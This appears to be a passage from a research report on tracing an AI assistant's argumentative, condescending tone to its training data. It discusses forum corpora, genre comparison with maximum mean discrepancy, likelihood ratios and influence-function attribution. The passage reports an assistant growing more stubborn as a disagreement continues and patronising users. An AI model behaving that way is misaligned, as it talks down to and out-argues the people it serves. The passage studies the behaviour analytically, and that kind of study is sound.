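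Their classifier accepts up to 8,192 tokens, so its input would include more of the comments under an article, but it assigns each page only one format. They also had to merge comment sections with discussion forums because models couldn't reliably distinguish them. A separate classifier assigns each page a topic, and software development is one of the options. Combining the two labels would separate most programmers' forums from discussions of other topics, such as football.

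Neither classifier measures tone. A friendly exchange about knitting and a flame war about text editors both count as discussions, so an investigator would have to sample pages from that category and label how people treat each other.

### Do long quarrels leave too much text?

Even if most people online are reasonable, online text may not be representative of them. One forum commenter argues this about public conversations in general: two people who keep talking past each other produce much more training data than two people who stop once one of them notices the discussion is going nowhere. A model trained on these conversations would therefore learn more from the people who persist. An assistant also has to reply to every message, so it can't leave an unproductive discussion.

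The kernel study gives some idea of the size of this effect. Threads with an argument averaged 13.4 emails, and the others averaged 5.0. Arguments occurred in 10.3% of threads, so their share of all emails was:

(0.103 × 13.4) ÷ (0.103 × 13.4 + 0.897 × 5.0) ≈ 0.23

This agrees with the actual count, 361 of 1,545. In training data that includes every email, arguments would therefore appear more than twice as often as one would expect from the number of threads. But the comparison is between threads with and without an argument, while the claim is about quarrels that continue and those that people abandon. Long threads also give people more opportunities to disagree, so the arguments may not have made them long.

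In 24 of the 86 cases where a maintainer was uncivil, the developer dropped the discussion, usually without leaving a reply for a model to learn from. Ten developers retaliated, which is 12% of all 86 and 16% of the 62 who did not drop out. The dropouts therefore raise the rate of retaliation among the remaining developers only modestly, and most of the remaining replies are still civil.

Pretraining gives every token the same weight, so a 500-word rebuttal contributes far more to training than "You're right, thanks." But each reply has only one beginning, so the two count equally when the model learns how a reply to a given message is likely to begin. The rebuttal's extra length mostly teaches the model how to continue a rebuttal once it has started one.

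The selection effect should be stronger later in a dispute, because by the eighth message most people inclined to concede or leave have done so, and the writers who remain are unusually stubborn. A model that imitates them would become more stubborn as a disagreement went on. This would fit Cohen's observation that Claude adds a new distinction in each further reply, but neither this effect nor the flame wars themselves explain the sudden change in April 2026.

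Testing this requires complete threads with timestamps, reply links and user names, which a crawl of separate pages often doesn't preserve. The kernel list's public archive would be a good place to start. Researchers would draw disputes at random, giving short ones the same chance as long ones, and record at each turn whether the person conceded, objected again or stopped replying. They should count someone as having quit the dispute only if that person soon posted elsewhere on the list, because others may have gone offline.

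If the argument is right, the share of replies that concede should fall as disputes get longer. Researchers could test whether a base model has learned this pattern by cutting the same disputes off after two, four and eight messages and having the model write the next message. If the model concedes less often after more messages, and the drop is about as large as it is for people, it probably learned the pattern from disputes like these. If people concede as often in the eighth message as in the second, long disputes would still make up much of the training text, but they wouldn't explain why an assistant keeps arguing.

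## Comparing the assistant's language with candidate genres

A model trained on a lot of mailing-list text may not write replies that read like a mailing list. To find out, an investigator compares its replies with human replies from several genres to see which is closest. This comparison is easy to do badly, and even a good one is weaker evidence of where the style came from than one might expect.

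### Choosing what to compare

Comparing all of an assistant's output with a whole mailing-list archive would mix differences in argumentative style with differences in topic and type of text. The archive contains patches and announcements that aren't replies, and the assistant writes about recipes as well as code.

*Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) compared 15,881 ChatGPT conversations with 10,784 conversations between people. ChatGPT's turns averaged 1,008 words, against 63 for people in the same conversational role, so the study compared the two speakers within each collection and measured how closely each turn followed the one before it. ChatGPT used more moral language than its users did, while the two speakers in conversations between people differed little.

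The human partners chatted as equals, whereas ChatGPT was answering requests. A human teacher might also moralise more than the students asking the questions. Separating the effect of the machine from that of the role requires human conversations with the same unequal roles.

For an argumentative assistant, the investigator should keep only turns that answer someone, remove quoted text and code, and match the replies on topic and length. Nieth and colleagues cut both human and model texts to 400 to 440 tokens. The investigator could combine shorter replies into bundles of that size, using the same method for every genre. The kernel list doesn't cover subjects such as cooking, so it can be compared with the assistant only on technical topics.

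Before giving the assistant a real message from the list and comparing its reply with the human one, it would be better to reword the message as an ordinary user's question. The original wording would match the topics perfectly, but it would also give the assistant a register to imitate.

The comparison also needs rival genres in which people correct each other for a living, or at least as part of the job.

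| Genre | Who corrects whom | Features one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Patch review on a mailing list | A maintainer corrects a developer | Objections placed under quoted lines, requests for a new version |
| Journal peer review | A referee corrects researchers | "The authors" instead of "you", numbered major and minor points |
| Teaching | A teacher corrects a student | Questions to which the teacher knows the answer, praise before criticism |
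| Customer support | An employee corrects a customer | Apologies, thanks, offers of further help |
| Fact-checking | A journalist corrects a public claim | A verdict, named evidence, hardly any "you" |

*Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) compares students' reports from 2021 to 2025 with text from four language models and with articles by professional statisticians, another possible source of the students' style. Without the articles, students who had learned to write more like statisticians could have seemed to be copying a chatbot.

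### Maximum mean discrepancy

Nieth and colleagues' framework measures the distance between two collections of texts. It counts Biber's 67 features in each text and standardises the rates, so that each text becomes a point in a 67-dimensional space and each collection becomes a cloud of points.

Comparing only the centres of two clouds would hide how much the replies vary, just as pooling them does. *Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, compares the whole clouds. It starts from a similarity score for each pair of texts:

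similarity = exp(−*d*² ÷ 2σ²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two points, and σ, the *bandwidth*, sets how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. Identical texts score 1 and very different ones score close to 0. The squared MMD between collections A and B is then:

MMD² = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If collections A and B come from the same population, a text is about as similar to texts in the other collection as to those in its own, and MMD² is close to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average similarity is 0.50 within the assistant's replies, 0.46 within the mailing list and 0.40 between them. MMD² is then 0.50 + 0.46 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.16.

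The name "maximum mean discrepancy" (MMD) comes from an equivalent definition. A smooth function of a text's features can give each text a score. The MMD is the largest difference between the two collections' average scores that any such function from a limited class can produce.

Two samples of human writing also differ a little by chance. Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew two separate sets of human texts from the same register and measured the distance between them (MMD²). With 600 texts per set, the distance seldom exceeded about 0.0025, which gives a baseline for judging the models. Smaller samples produced larger distances, so an investigator should use equally large samples for every genre. Otherwise a genre with few texts would look further from the assistant's language than it is.

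Nieth and colleagues standardised the features and set the bandwidth separately for each register, so their distances aren't comparable between registers. To rank genres by their distance from the assistant's language, the investigator would have to use the same means, standard deviations and bandwidth for all of them. Repeating the ranking on many random samples would show how often each genre ranks closest.

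### What the framework found

Nieth and colleagues tested seven finetuned open models: Apertus 70B, two versions of Llama, two of Qwen and two of Gemma. Each prompt described a particular human text without quoting it. All the human texts predate ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

| Register | Human texts | Information in the prompt | Closest to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken conversation | Transcripts from the British National Corpus 2014 | Speakers, setting and topics | Qwen |
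| Academic writing | Introductions to computational linguistics papers | Title and abstract | Apertus 70B |
| Instructions | wikiHow articles | Title and headline | Apertus 70B |
| Creative writing | Stories from a Reddit forum | The story idea that the human writer had used | Qwen |
| News | BBC articles | A one-sentence summary | Qwen |

In every register, every model was further from the human texts than the baseline allows. Larger models weren't consistently closer. Showing the models up to three human examples usually helped only a little. Five wordings of the conversation prompt produced the same ranking of models, which is reassuring given how much prompt wording mattered in the study by Dentella and colleagues.

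The gap was especially large for conversation, where all seven models scored lower than people on Biber's first dimension, meaning their dialogue was less involved and more informational. Part of the gap may exist because the models wrote scripts, while the human texts were transcripts of real talk. A novelist's dialogue might differ from a transcript in the same direction. Adding human-written dialogue to the test would show how much of the gap is specific to models.

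In academic writing, all models except Apertus scored higher than people on the narrative dimension. They may have done so without telling stories, because present participial clauses also raise the narrative score, and the models used too many of these while using the past tense less than people did. On the persuasion dimension, human stories and wikiHow articles tended to score higher than the models' versions.

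In nearly every register, the models used longer words, more nominalisations and more adjectives before nouns than humans did. Other differences were specific to one register, such as formal constructions like "the person to whom I spoke" in casual conversation. The models' texts also varied less than human texts in every register except conversation.

Models from the same family wrote alike even when their sizes were very different. But Milička and colleagues found that models from the same company usually did not group together, although some of them may share a base model. If pretraining text largely determined style, models that share a base model would probably resemble each other.

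None of the five registers consists of replies that correct someone, and the models did not include Claude or ChatGPT. The study therefore provides a way to measure distance, but no evidence about which genre an argumentative assistant resembles.

### From resemblance to origin

Even if a fair comparison finds that an assistant's replies are closest to mailing list posts, that doesn't show the style came from them. A reward for correcting users could produce much the same language, because people on mailing lists also correct each other.

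Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Before the comparison, the investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that the style came from mailing lists and an 80% chance that a reward for correcting users produced it. If it came from the lists, the probability that they turn out to be the nearest genre is 0.9. If the reward produced it, the probability is 0.6. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the style came from mailing lists is now:

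(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 27%

The result has raised the probability by only seven percentage points. The increase depends on the *likelihood ratio*, 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, which measures how much better one explanation predicts the result than the other does. The result is weak evidence because its probability is 0.9 under one explanation but still 0.6 under the other.

Forensic linguists use the same ratio when a court wants to know whether a suspect wrote a threatening message. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues, 2026) explains that the top of the ratio reflects how similar the texts are, and the bottom reflects how typical their shared features are of people in general. If the suspect's other writing and the message both use many commas, that is weak evidence when most people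 do too. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) uses simulations to show that scores based on similarity alone are inadequate, and naming the nearest genre relies on such a score.

Forensic researchers can calculate how often a method gives misleading results because they have texts by known authors. Ghatpande and colleagues, for example, used two blog posts from each of 2,287 people. There is no comparable collection of assistants whose style has a known origin, so any values that replaced the 0.9 and the 0.6 would be educated guesses.

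The example also treats the two explanations as mutually exclusive, but both would be partly right if a reward favoured a register that the model had learned from mailing lists.

### Which similarities are strong evidence

Biologists face a similar problem when they infer common ancestry from shared traits. Sharks and dolphins are both shaped like torpedoes, but this is poor evidence of a close relationship because the shape helps any animal swim. The National Humanities Center's *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin's Origin* (2010) contrasts this shape with the tailbone that humans share with monkeys, which is good evidence of common ancestry because it is useless to humans.

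Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, put this idea into mathematical form. In a simple model of evolution, the likelihood ratio for common over separate ancestry is:

1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × exp(−2*rt*)

Here *p* is the probability that a species has the trait, *r* is the rate of change, and *t* is the time since the common ancestor. If the ancestor is very recent, the ratio is close to 1/*p*, which is 2 for a trait found in half of all species and 100 for a trait found in one species in a hundred. The evidence weakens as *t* increases, and when *rt* is 1, the two ratios fall to about 1.1 and 14.

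The most informative features would therefore be rare ones that are peculiar to one genre and have no purpose in the assistant's task. Kernel reviewers, for example, ask developers to send a "v2", meaning a corrected version of the patch. If an assistant asked a user to send a v2 of a cover letter, a reward for correction wouldn't explain the request. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probability of seeing this habit is 0.3 if the style came from mailing lists and 0.01 if the reward produced it. The ratio is 30, which raises the investigator's 20% to about 88%. The habit doesn't have to be likely under the mailing-list explanation, as long as it is much less likely under the other one.

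Useful features can sometimes be strong evidence too. Sober and Steel mention the genetic code, which every organism needs but biologists still regard as strong evidence of common ancestry. A comparable feature in writing is a useful convention that could be replaced by many others that work equally well. For example, programmers often put "nit:" before a trivial objection. Marking an objection as trivial is useful anywhere, but few people outside programming would choose that word.

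Several such features would be better evidence than one, but the investigator can't just multiply their ratios, because a writer who uses one programmers' convention probably uses others. Ghatpande and colleagues handled this with logistic regression, which estimates from examples how much weight each kind of evidence should have.

Helgeson (2016) argues in *Modus Darwin reconsidered* that inferring common ancestry from similarity has serious limitations even in biology. A language model also learns from thousands of genres at once, so the question is how much each one contributed rather than which one is the ancestor. Finetuning tends to remove the odd, useless habits that would best identify a source, so if an assistant never asks for a v2, that is only weak evidence against the mailing-list explanation. The investigator should look for such habits in the base model as well.

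### The case of the em dash

Goedecke, in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, suggests that models picked up the em dash from old books. GPT-3.5 rarely used it, while GPT-4o used it about ten times as often. AI companies seem to have started scanning printed books between the two models. Dashes were most common in English around 1860, at about 0.35% of words, compared with 0.25–0.275% in recent decades.

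The size of the effect is a problem for this explanation. Even a model that wrote exactly like the books of 1860 would use only about 3.5 dashes per 1,000 words. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) reports 4.12 for GPT-4o, which is close, but 10.62 for GPT-4.1. Goedecke, who calls the theory largely speculation, also asks why the rest of the prose doesn't read like *Moby-Dick* if the dashes came from old books. The same question applies to mailing lists. If an assistant objects the way mailing-list posters do but has none of their other habits, something else may have produced the objections.

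Goedecke tested another possible source, the African English of the workers who rate replies. Dashes made up only 0.022% of words in a collection of Nigerian English, so this genre does not match the assistant's use of dashes.

Freeburg proposes another source, markdown, a simple formatting language common on programmers' sites, in which dashes separate items and sections. Freeburg assumes that all twelve models in the study trained on plenty of markdown, but their em dash rates ranged from zero, for two Llama models, to 10.62. Freeburg concludes that finetuning amplifies or suppresses a tendency that pretraining created. The base version of one Llama model did use em dashes, but only four in 8,186 words, which is near the bottom of the human range.

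As Freeburg acknowledges, this account is hard to disprove, because it attributes a high rate to amplification and a low rate to suppression. The mailing-list explanation could become just as hard to disprove, so its supporters should say, before making the comparison, which result would count against it.

The study also shows that a prompt can easily change a comparison. When Freeburg asked for plain prose without markdown, Claude Opus 4.6's em dash rate fell from 9.09 per 1,000 words to 0.19, while GPT-4.1's fell only from 10.62 to 9.10. Human essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so the instruction moved Claude's rate from well within the human range to just below it.

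### How a comparison can mislead

If the resemblance is due to a shared topic, the nearest genre will change with the subject. The assistant's language might be closest to a mailing list when discussing code and to a gardening forum when discussing roses. Repeating the comparison with only function words would reduce this effect, because their rates depend less on topic.

A shared purpose is harder to detect because it affects replies on every topic. One test would be to ask people who have never used technical mailing lists to answer the same messages as the assistant and correct any mistakes in them. If their replies resemble mailing-list posts as closely as the assistant's do, the task is enough to explain the resemblance.

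Text by earlier models can get into a human genre and make it resemble an assistant more than it used to. If this has happened to a forum, the assistant should resemble its posts from 2025 much more than its posts from 2021. Using only posts from before ChatGPT's release, as Nieth and colleagues did, keeps the human sample from being affected in this way. But the assistant may also have learned its manner from older assistants' replies. Milička and colleagues liken the old base model davinci-002 to steel made before the first nuclear tests, because its training text predates most model output. If such a model already shows the resemblance, older assistants aren't needed to explain it.

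Finally, one genre will always be the nearest, even if the true source isn't among the candidates. A warning sign is that the nearest genre is still far outside the range of human variation, or that it stops being the nearest as soon as the investigator adds another. Outsiders can't add every genre that matters, because some aren't public, such as the conversations between Anthropic employees that Cohen also suspected. If those employees write to each other the way programmers do on mailing lists, a comparison without their messages would point to the mailing lists instead.

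## Scoring training documents by their gradients

An assistant's replies can closely resemble posts on a mailing list even if the model learned nothing from that list. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without a particular post and see whether its replies change, but nobody can do this for each of the billions of documents in a pretraining collection. *Influence functions* estimate the result of this test from a single trained model. They are among the most widely studied methods of *data attribution*, which means estimating how much particular training documents contributed to a model's behaviour.

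### From leaving a document out to a formula

The calculation uses the model's *loss* on a text, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. A low loss means the model predicts the text well, and training reduces the average loss over the training documents. If leaving a document out of training would raise the loss on a reply, the document made that reply more likely.

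Instead of removing the document outright, the investigator calculates what would happen if it counted very slightly less in training, then scales the result up to full removal. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive the formula in this way. It is a product of three terms:

influence = query gradient × inverse Hessian × document gradient

The *document gradient* contains one number for each of the model's parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Each number shows how the loss on the document would change if that parameter increased a little. At the end of training, the gradients of all the documents cancel out when added together. Giving one document less weight upsets this balance, so the parameters shift.

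How far the parameters shift depends on the *Hessian*, which describes the curvature of the average training loss, or how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their final values. In directions where it rises sharply, reducing one document's weight hardly moves the parameters. Where the loss is nearly flat, they move further. Multiplying the document gradient by the inverse of the Hessian gives the size and direction of the shift.

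The *query* is the reply under investigation, and the *query gradient* shows how the loss on that reply depends on each parameter. Multiplying this gradient by the shift estimates the change in the loss on the reply. A positive score means the document made the reply more likely, and a negative score means it made the reply less likely. Strictly, one should also divide by the number of training documents, but this doesn't affect the ranking.

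A model with only two parameters shows why the Hessian matters. The numbers are invented, and the two parameters don't interact.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Query gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Curvature | 10 | 1 |
| Gradient of document A | 3 | 0 |
| Gradient of document B | 0 | 2 |

Document A scores 2 × 3 ÷ 10 = 0.6, and document B scores 1 × 2 ÷ 1 = 2. If we didn't divide by the curvature, the scores would be 6 and 2, and document A would rank higher. Document A has a larger gradient, on a parameter that affects the reply more, but it scores lower because the loss on the rest of the training data rises more steeply when that parameter changes.

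### Approximations for large models

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 64 billion billion entries, which makes it far too large to compute or invert. Every practical method therefore replaces it with something smaller.

*K-FAC* (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) ignores the connections between layers. Within each layer, it describes the curvature with two small tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, and treats the inputs and gradients as statistically independent. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 280 trillion entries with 34 million. The investigator also adds a small amount, called *damping*, to the curvature, because some of it may be zero and zero has no inverse. A refinement called EK-FAC corrects part of the error but requires another pass over the data, and Sindlinger and colleagues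 found that it made little difference.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed *TrackStar* to search an entire pretraining collection. It processes each gradient in four steps:

1. Divide each component by its typical size during training, so that a few unusually active parameters don't dominate.
2. Compress the gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves the similarities between gradients.
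3. Correct for curvature, using a table of how the compressed gradients vary together. The table includes the gradients of the queries, which reduces the weight of anything the queries have in common, such as the wording of a question template.
4. Scale the gradient to length 1, so that only its direction matters.

The score is then the similarity between the processed gradients of the document and the query. The documents' compressed gradients don't depend on the query, so the investigator can store them and reuse them for other replies. These gradients took up 87 terabytes for the collection that Chang and colleagues searched.

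The third step could cause trouble in a study of tone. If every query is a condescending reply, TrackStar may reduce the weight of condescension because all the queries share it. Using ordinary replies to build that part of the table should avoid this.

The cheapest method, *gradient similarity*, makes no correction for curvature and simply compares the directions of the two gradients.

### Theoretical doubts

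The formula is reliable when a model's training loss is shaped like a bowl and training has reached the bottom. Large networks don't meet either condition. As Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) explain in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, a large network's loss has flat directions, in which the parameters can change without changing the loss, so the Hessian has no inverse. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum.

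Damping makes the calculation possible but changes what it estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore interprets a score as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of what retraining without the sentence would do.

Even an exact leave-one-out score would be noisy, because two training runs on the same data can give different models, and the effect of a single document may be smaller than that difference. Redundancy is a more serious problem for studying genres. If a model learns the same habit from a thousand forum posts, removing one of them changes almost nothing, even though removing them all might change a lot.

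A document's effect can also depend on when it appears in training. Lee and colleagues trained a small network to recognise the features of animals and plants. Learning about dogs helped it learn about sparrows while it was still separating animals from plants, but hindered it once it began separating mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog example confirmed the pattern. They also found abrupt changes in influence in language models. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that the kinds of text that move a model most towards its final parameters change during pretraining.

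Most studies calculate influence only from the finished model, whose gradients may show little trace of a habit learned early. For a model with published checkpoints, such as Olmo 3, an investigator could repeat the calculation at several points in pretraining.

### Influential documents and relevant ones

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on an 8-billion-parameter model that they had trained on C4, a collection of web text with 365 million passages and about 160 billion tokens. They used 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located, and retrieved ten passages for each. TrackStar found at least one passage that stated the fact in 51.5% of cases, compared with 84.5% for BM25, a keyword search that gives more weight to rare words and doesn't use the model.

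TrackStar did better than BM25 when Chang and colleagues measured how passages affected the model. They trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage and checked whether the right answer became more likely. The answer's probability rose by an average of 2.11% for TrackStar's passages and 0.83% for BM25's. In a separate search of Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices had more effect than sentences known to state the fact (0.90% against 0.52%). However, the test favours methods like TrackStar, because a training step changes the parameters according to the passage's gradient, which TrackStar also uses to score passages.

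Some of the influential passages are easy to explain. For an answer about where an Ethiopian man had died, the top passage was about a different man with the same first name. Other passages look like noise. For the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, the top passage advertised a podcast episode about comics and 1990s nostalgia.

These results matter for tone because a document may make condescending replies more likely without being condescending itself. Finding few rude documents among the top hundred would therefore not rule out the training text as a cause. A keyword search could also find thousands of patronising posts that had hardly any effect on the model.

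### A test with a known answer

Training the model for one more step on a passage can show that the passage can affect the model, but not that the model originally learned the fact from it. Sindlinger and colleagues designed a stricter test. They removed all the sentences their filters could find with a certain property, then trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the test items that a model trained on everything got right and the second model got wrong. The removed sentences presumably made the difference on these items, so a good method should rank those sentences near the top.

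The largest of these models had about 356 million parameters and was trained on 5.6 billion tokens of text. The table shows, for four grammatical properties, how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences came from the removed set on average.

| Property | Right and wrong example | Test items | K-FAC | TrackStar | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are" with a quantity | There are few cars / There are all cars | 69 | 86% | 78% | 77% |
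| Words that need a negative or similar context | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 33 | 51% | 45% | 35% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 191 | 50% | 15% | 37% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 354 | 30% | 20% | 12% |

Facts were also difficult, with a best result of 35% for the model trained on this text and 26% for another trained on Wikipedia. BM25 scored perfectly on reflexive pronouns because the right and wrong sentences differ only in the pronoun, which a keyword search can match. It tied with the best influence method on questions and did worse on everything else.

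Many of the remaining top-ranked sentences were relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun but could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences under K-FAC mentioned only one of the fact's two names, and 19% mentioned both.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so some test items may have changed from right to wrong by chance. This would make the methods look worse than they are, because the removed sentences would be unrelated to those items.

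Tone will probably be at least as hard to trace as reflexive pronouns, because English has only a few words like "himself", whereas condescension can take almost any form.

### Attribution of style to authors

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested style attribution in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They trained a small model on 2 million tokens from Project Gutenberg, an online archive of books. They then gave the model a sentence by one of the writers in that text, let it continue, and searched the training text for the passages that had influenced the continuation.

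This method reverses the usual calculation by training one copy of the model to make the continuation more likely and another to make it less likely, then comparing the two copies' losses on every training passage. The passages with the largest differences rank highest. The method relies on the hypothesis that if training on a passage affects the model's prediction of the continuation, training on the continuation should affect its prediction of the passage.

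To evaluate the results, Berdoz and colleagues trained the original model for one step on the ten top-ranked passages and measured the change in the probability of the continuation.

| Method of choosing ten passages | Average change in probability |
|---|---|
| Bidirectional method | 355% |
| Gecko, a search by similarity of meaning | 216% |
| BM25 | 103% |
| TrackStar, without its correction for what queries have in common | 56% |
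| Random choice | 50% |

With one passage instead of ten, Gecko came first. The measure also ignores the direction of the change, so a passage that made the continuation much less likely would count as a success. A small retraining check is more reassuring. For four continuations, removing the bidirectional method's 20 to 100 top-ranked passages and retraining raised the loss more than removing those chosen by any of the other methods.

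The evidence that the method finds style in particular is much weaker. Nobody knows which passages shaped the style of a continuation, so Berdoz and colleagues assumed that those passages should resemble the book that supplied the opening sentence. In their example, the sentence comes from Edward P. Roe's *His Sombre Rivals*, and the model continues with a confused first-person battle scene. The bidirectional method and Gecko both retrieve first-person battle scenes from the same novel.

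But these passages share both an author and a subject with the continuation. The words that contributed most to the bidirectional method's score included several instances of "I", which could reflect style, but also "flag" and "bullets", which reflect the subject. An investigator looking for the source of a condescending answer about Python could similarly end up with a list of documents about Python.

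### Comparing two wordings of the same reply

To isolate the property they were interested in, Sindlinger and colleagues calculated every training sentence's influence on the right version of each test item and subtracted its influence on the wrong one. Since the two versions were nearly identical, the influence of what they shared largely cancelled out. For reflexive pronouns and words like "anymore", ranking sentences by their influence on the right version alone was not enough.

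Applied to tone, the method would need pairs of replies that give the same information in different ways. Suppose a user asks why a loop in a Python program ends too soon:

- Condescending: "The loop stops one step early. You need to understand that ranges exclude the last value."
- Plain: "The loop stops one step early. This happens in Python because ranges exclude the last value."

The investigator would calculate each document's influence on both replies and rank documents by the difference:

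contrast = influence on the condescending wording − influence on the plain wording

With invented scores, three documents might come out like this:

| Document | Influence on condescending wording | Influence on plain wording | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Python tutorial about ranges | 0.42 | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| A mailing-list post scolding a newcomer | 0.20 | 0.08 | +0.12 |
| A parenting column with "You need to understand that teenagers sleep late" | 0.17 | 0.04 | +0.13 |

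The tutorial has the most influence on the condescending reply only because of its subject, and the contrast removes it from the top of the list. The parenting column then comes first because it contains the same phrase as the reply, even though it may not be condescending. This could happen in a real experiment. Of the sentences with reflexive pronouns that K-FAC retrieved for Sindlinger and colleagues' largest model, 96% contained the same pronoun as the test sentence.

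A study would therefore need several hundred pairs that cover different subjects and different forms of condescension. The two versions in each pair should be about the same length, since a longer text usually has a lower total probability. People who didn't write the pairs should confirm that one version is more condescending and that both have the same content.

For each of 15 grammatical constructions, Dai and colleagues merged between 307 and 462 pairs into a single query. They gave more weight to pairs on which the model's preference was weak or wrong, and kept other pairs for testing. A similar query for the argumentative register could use pairs such as "Not quite, altitude matters too" and "Yes, and altitude matters too", which add the same fact, first as a correction and then as an agreement.

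The investigator can calculate gradients for any text, so the model doesn't have to produce the condescending reply itself. The method could therefore work on an open model that is always polite. But it would show which documents make condescension more likely in that model, and these may not be the ones that made another model condescending.

As an alternative to subtracting influences, *Concept Influence* (2026) focuses on a trait by using the model's internal representation of it in place of the wording of a reply.

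### From documents to genres

A list of influential documents becomes evidence about a genre when the investigator compares the genre's share of the list with its share of the training text:

enrichment = share of the top-ranked documents ÷ share of all documents

In a hypothetical example, mailing-list posts make up 0.1% of the training documents, so we would expect one by chance among the 1,000 documents with the highest contrast scores. Finding 40 would be a fortyfold enrichment.

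| Genre | Share of all documents | Number in the top 1,000 | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailing lists | 0.1% | 40 | 40 |
| Question-and-answer sites | 1% | 120 | 12 |
| Other discussion forums | 8% | 320 | 4 |
| Everything else | 90.9% | 520 | 0.6 |

Mailing lists are by far the most enriched genre, which means that a typical mailing-list post is much more likely to be influential than a typical web page. But they supply only 40 of the 1,000 top documents, so removing them would leave the other 960 in place. For a developer deciding what to filter, the 320 forum threads may matter more, even though their enrichment is only fourfold.

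Dai and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. In one construction they studied, "only" permits a word like "ever", as in "Only Bill would ever complain." About 0.09% of the training sentences contained this construction, compared with 6.5% of the 1,000 most influential sentences. It was about seventy times as common among the most influential sentences, but 935 of them didn't contain it.

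To test whether the other sentences mattered, they then retrained the model without the 60,000 most influential sentences that lacked the construction, about 2.5% of the training text. Accuracy fell by 42 percentage points more than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Across all 15 constructions, the median extra drop was about 12 points. The effect was fairly specific, since removing the sentences chosen for one construction reduced accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points. If tone works like grammar, a filter that removes only condescending text could leave in much of the text that teaches a model to be condescending.

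Enrichment also depends on where the list is cut off. For the same construction with "only", it was about 127 in the top 100 sentences and 11 in the top 60,000, so an investigator should report it at several cut-offs. Counting threads as well as posts would also help, because 40 posts that quote one another may all come from three arguments.

One measurement covers a source that the Hacker News commenter named, although it concerns mathematics. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) scored 5 million pretraining documents for two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For questions that required mathematical reasoning, text from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, was about ten times as common among the top-scoring documents as in the pretraining data.

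However, they found similar patterns at the bottom of the rankings, among the documents that made the answers less likely. An enriched genre can therefore contain some documents that strongly favour a reply and others that strongly disfavour it. In the invented example, an investigator should also count mailing-list posts among the 1,000 documents that most favour the plain wording. If there are also 40 in that group, mailing lists may have no overall effect on condescension.

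Ruis and colleagues calculated query gradients from finetuned models and document gradients from the corresponding base models, and they left out the finetuning data. That simplification is reasonable for studying how pretraining contributes to mathematics. In a study of tone, it would leave out one of the main possible sources, so the investigator should also score the example replies used in finetuning. Those scores still wouldn't account for a habit that came from reinforcement learning.

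### Very short texts and conflicting rankings

Scaling every gradient to length 1 corrects for the large gradients that long documents tend to have. When Chang and colleagues left out both this step and the curvature correction, the share of facts for which they found a supporting passage fell from 51.5% to 1.5%. But with scaling, a single word in a very short text can strongly affect its score. In the Wikipedia model of Sindlinger and colleagues, 22% of the top ten results for facts were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

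For tone, this could favour genres with many one-line messages. A forum reply consisting only of "You need to read the manual" might outrank a long, thoroughly patronising essay. Cutting all documents into pieces of equal length would make the comparison between genres fairer. Ruis and colleagues used pieces of 512 tokens. Very short posts would need separate treatment, such as combining several from the same thread.

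Different methods often identify different documents as important. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 finetuned models, using 1,000 training documents for each. The methods fell into four families, which used gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning from a separate model) and shared words. The rankings from gradients and embeddings were almost uncorrelated.

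They also tried to predict, from one method's scores, which of two documents another method would rank higher. When the two methods came from different families, the predictions were right more than 65% of the time only for the embedding and shared-word methods, compared with 50% for guessing. Small technical choices can also matter within a family. Sindlinger and colleagues applied K-FAC to the same 16 pairs of sentences twice, once with compressed gradients and once with the queries processed in batches. The rank correlations between the two sets of results ranged from 0.20 to 0.75.

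Schoenegger and Roth read some of the documents that each method rated as similar. Keyword search often picked up repeated prompt templates. The other kinds of method sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements of a model's knowledge cutoff date. The subjects differ, but in both the assistant tells the user what it can't or won't do. Such methods may therefore be able to respond to the manner of a reply, although the researchers inspected only 60 pairs of document lists.

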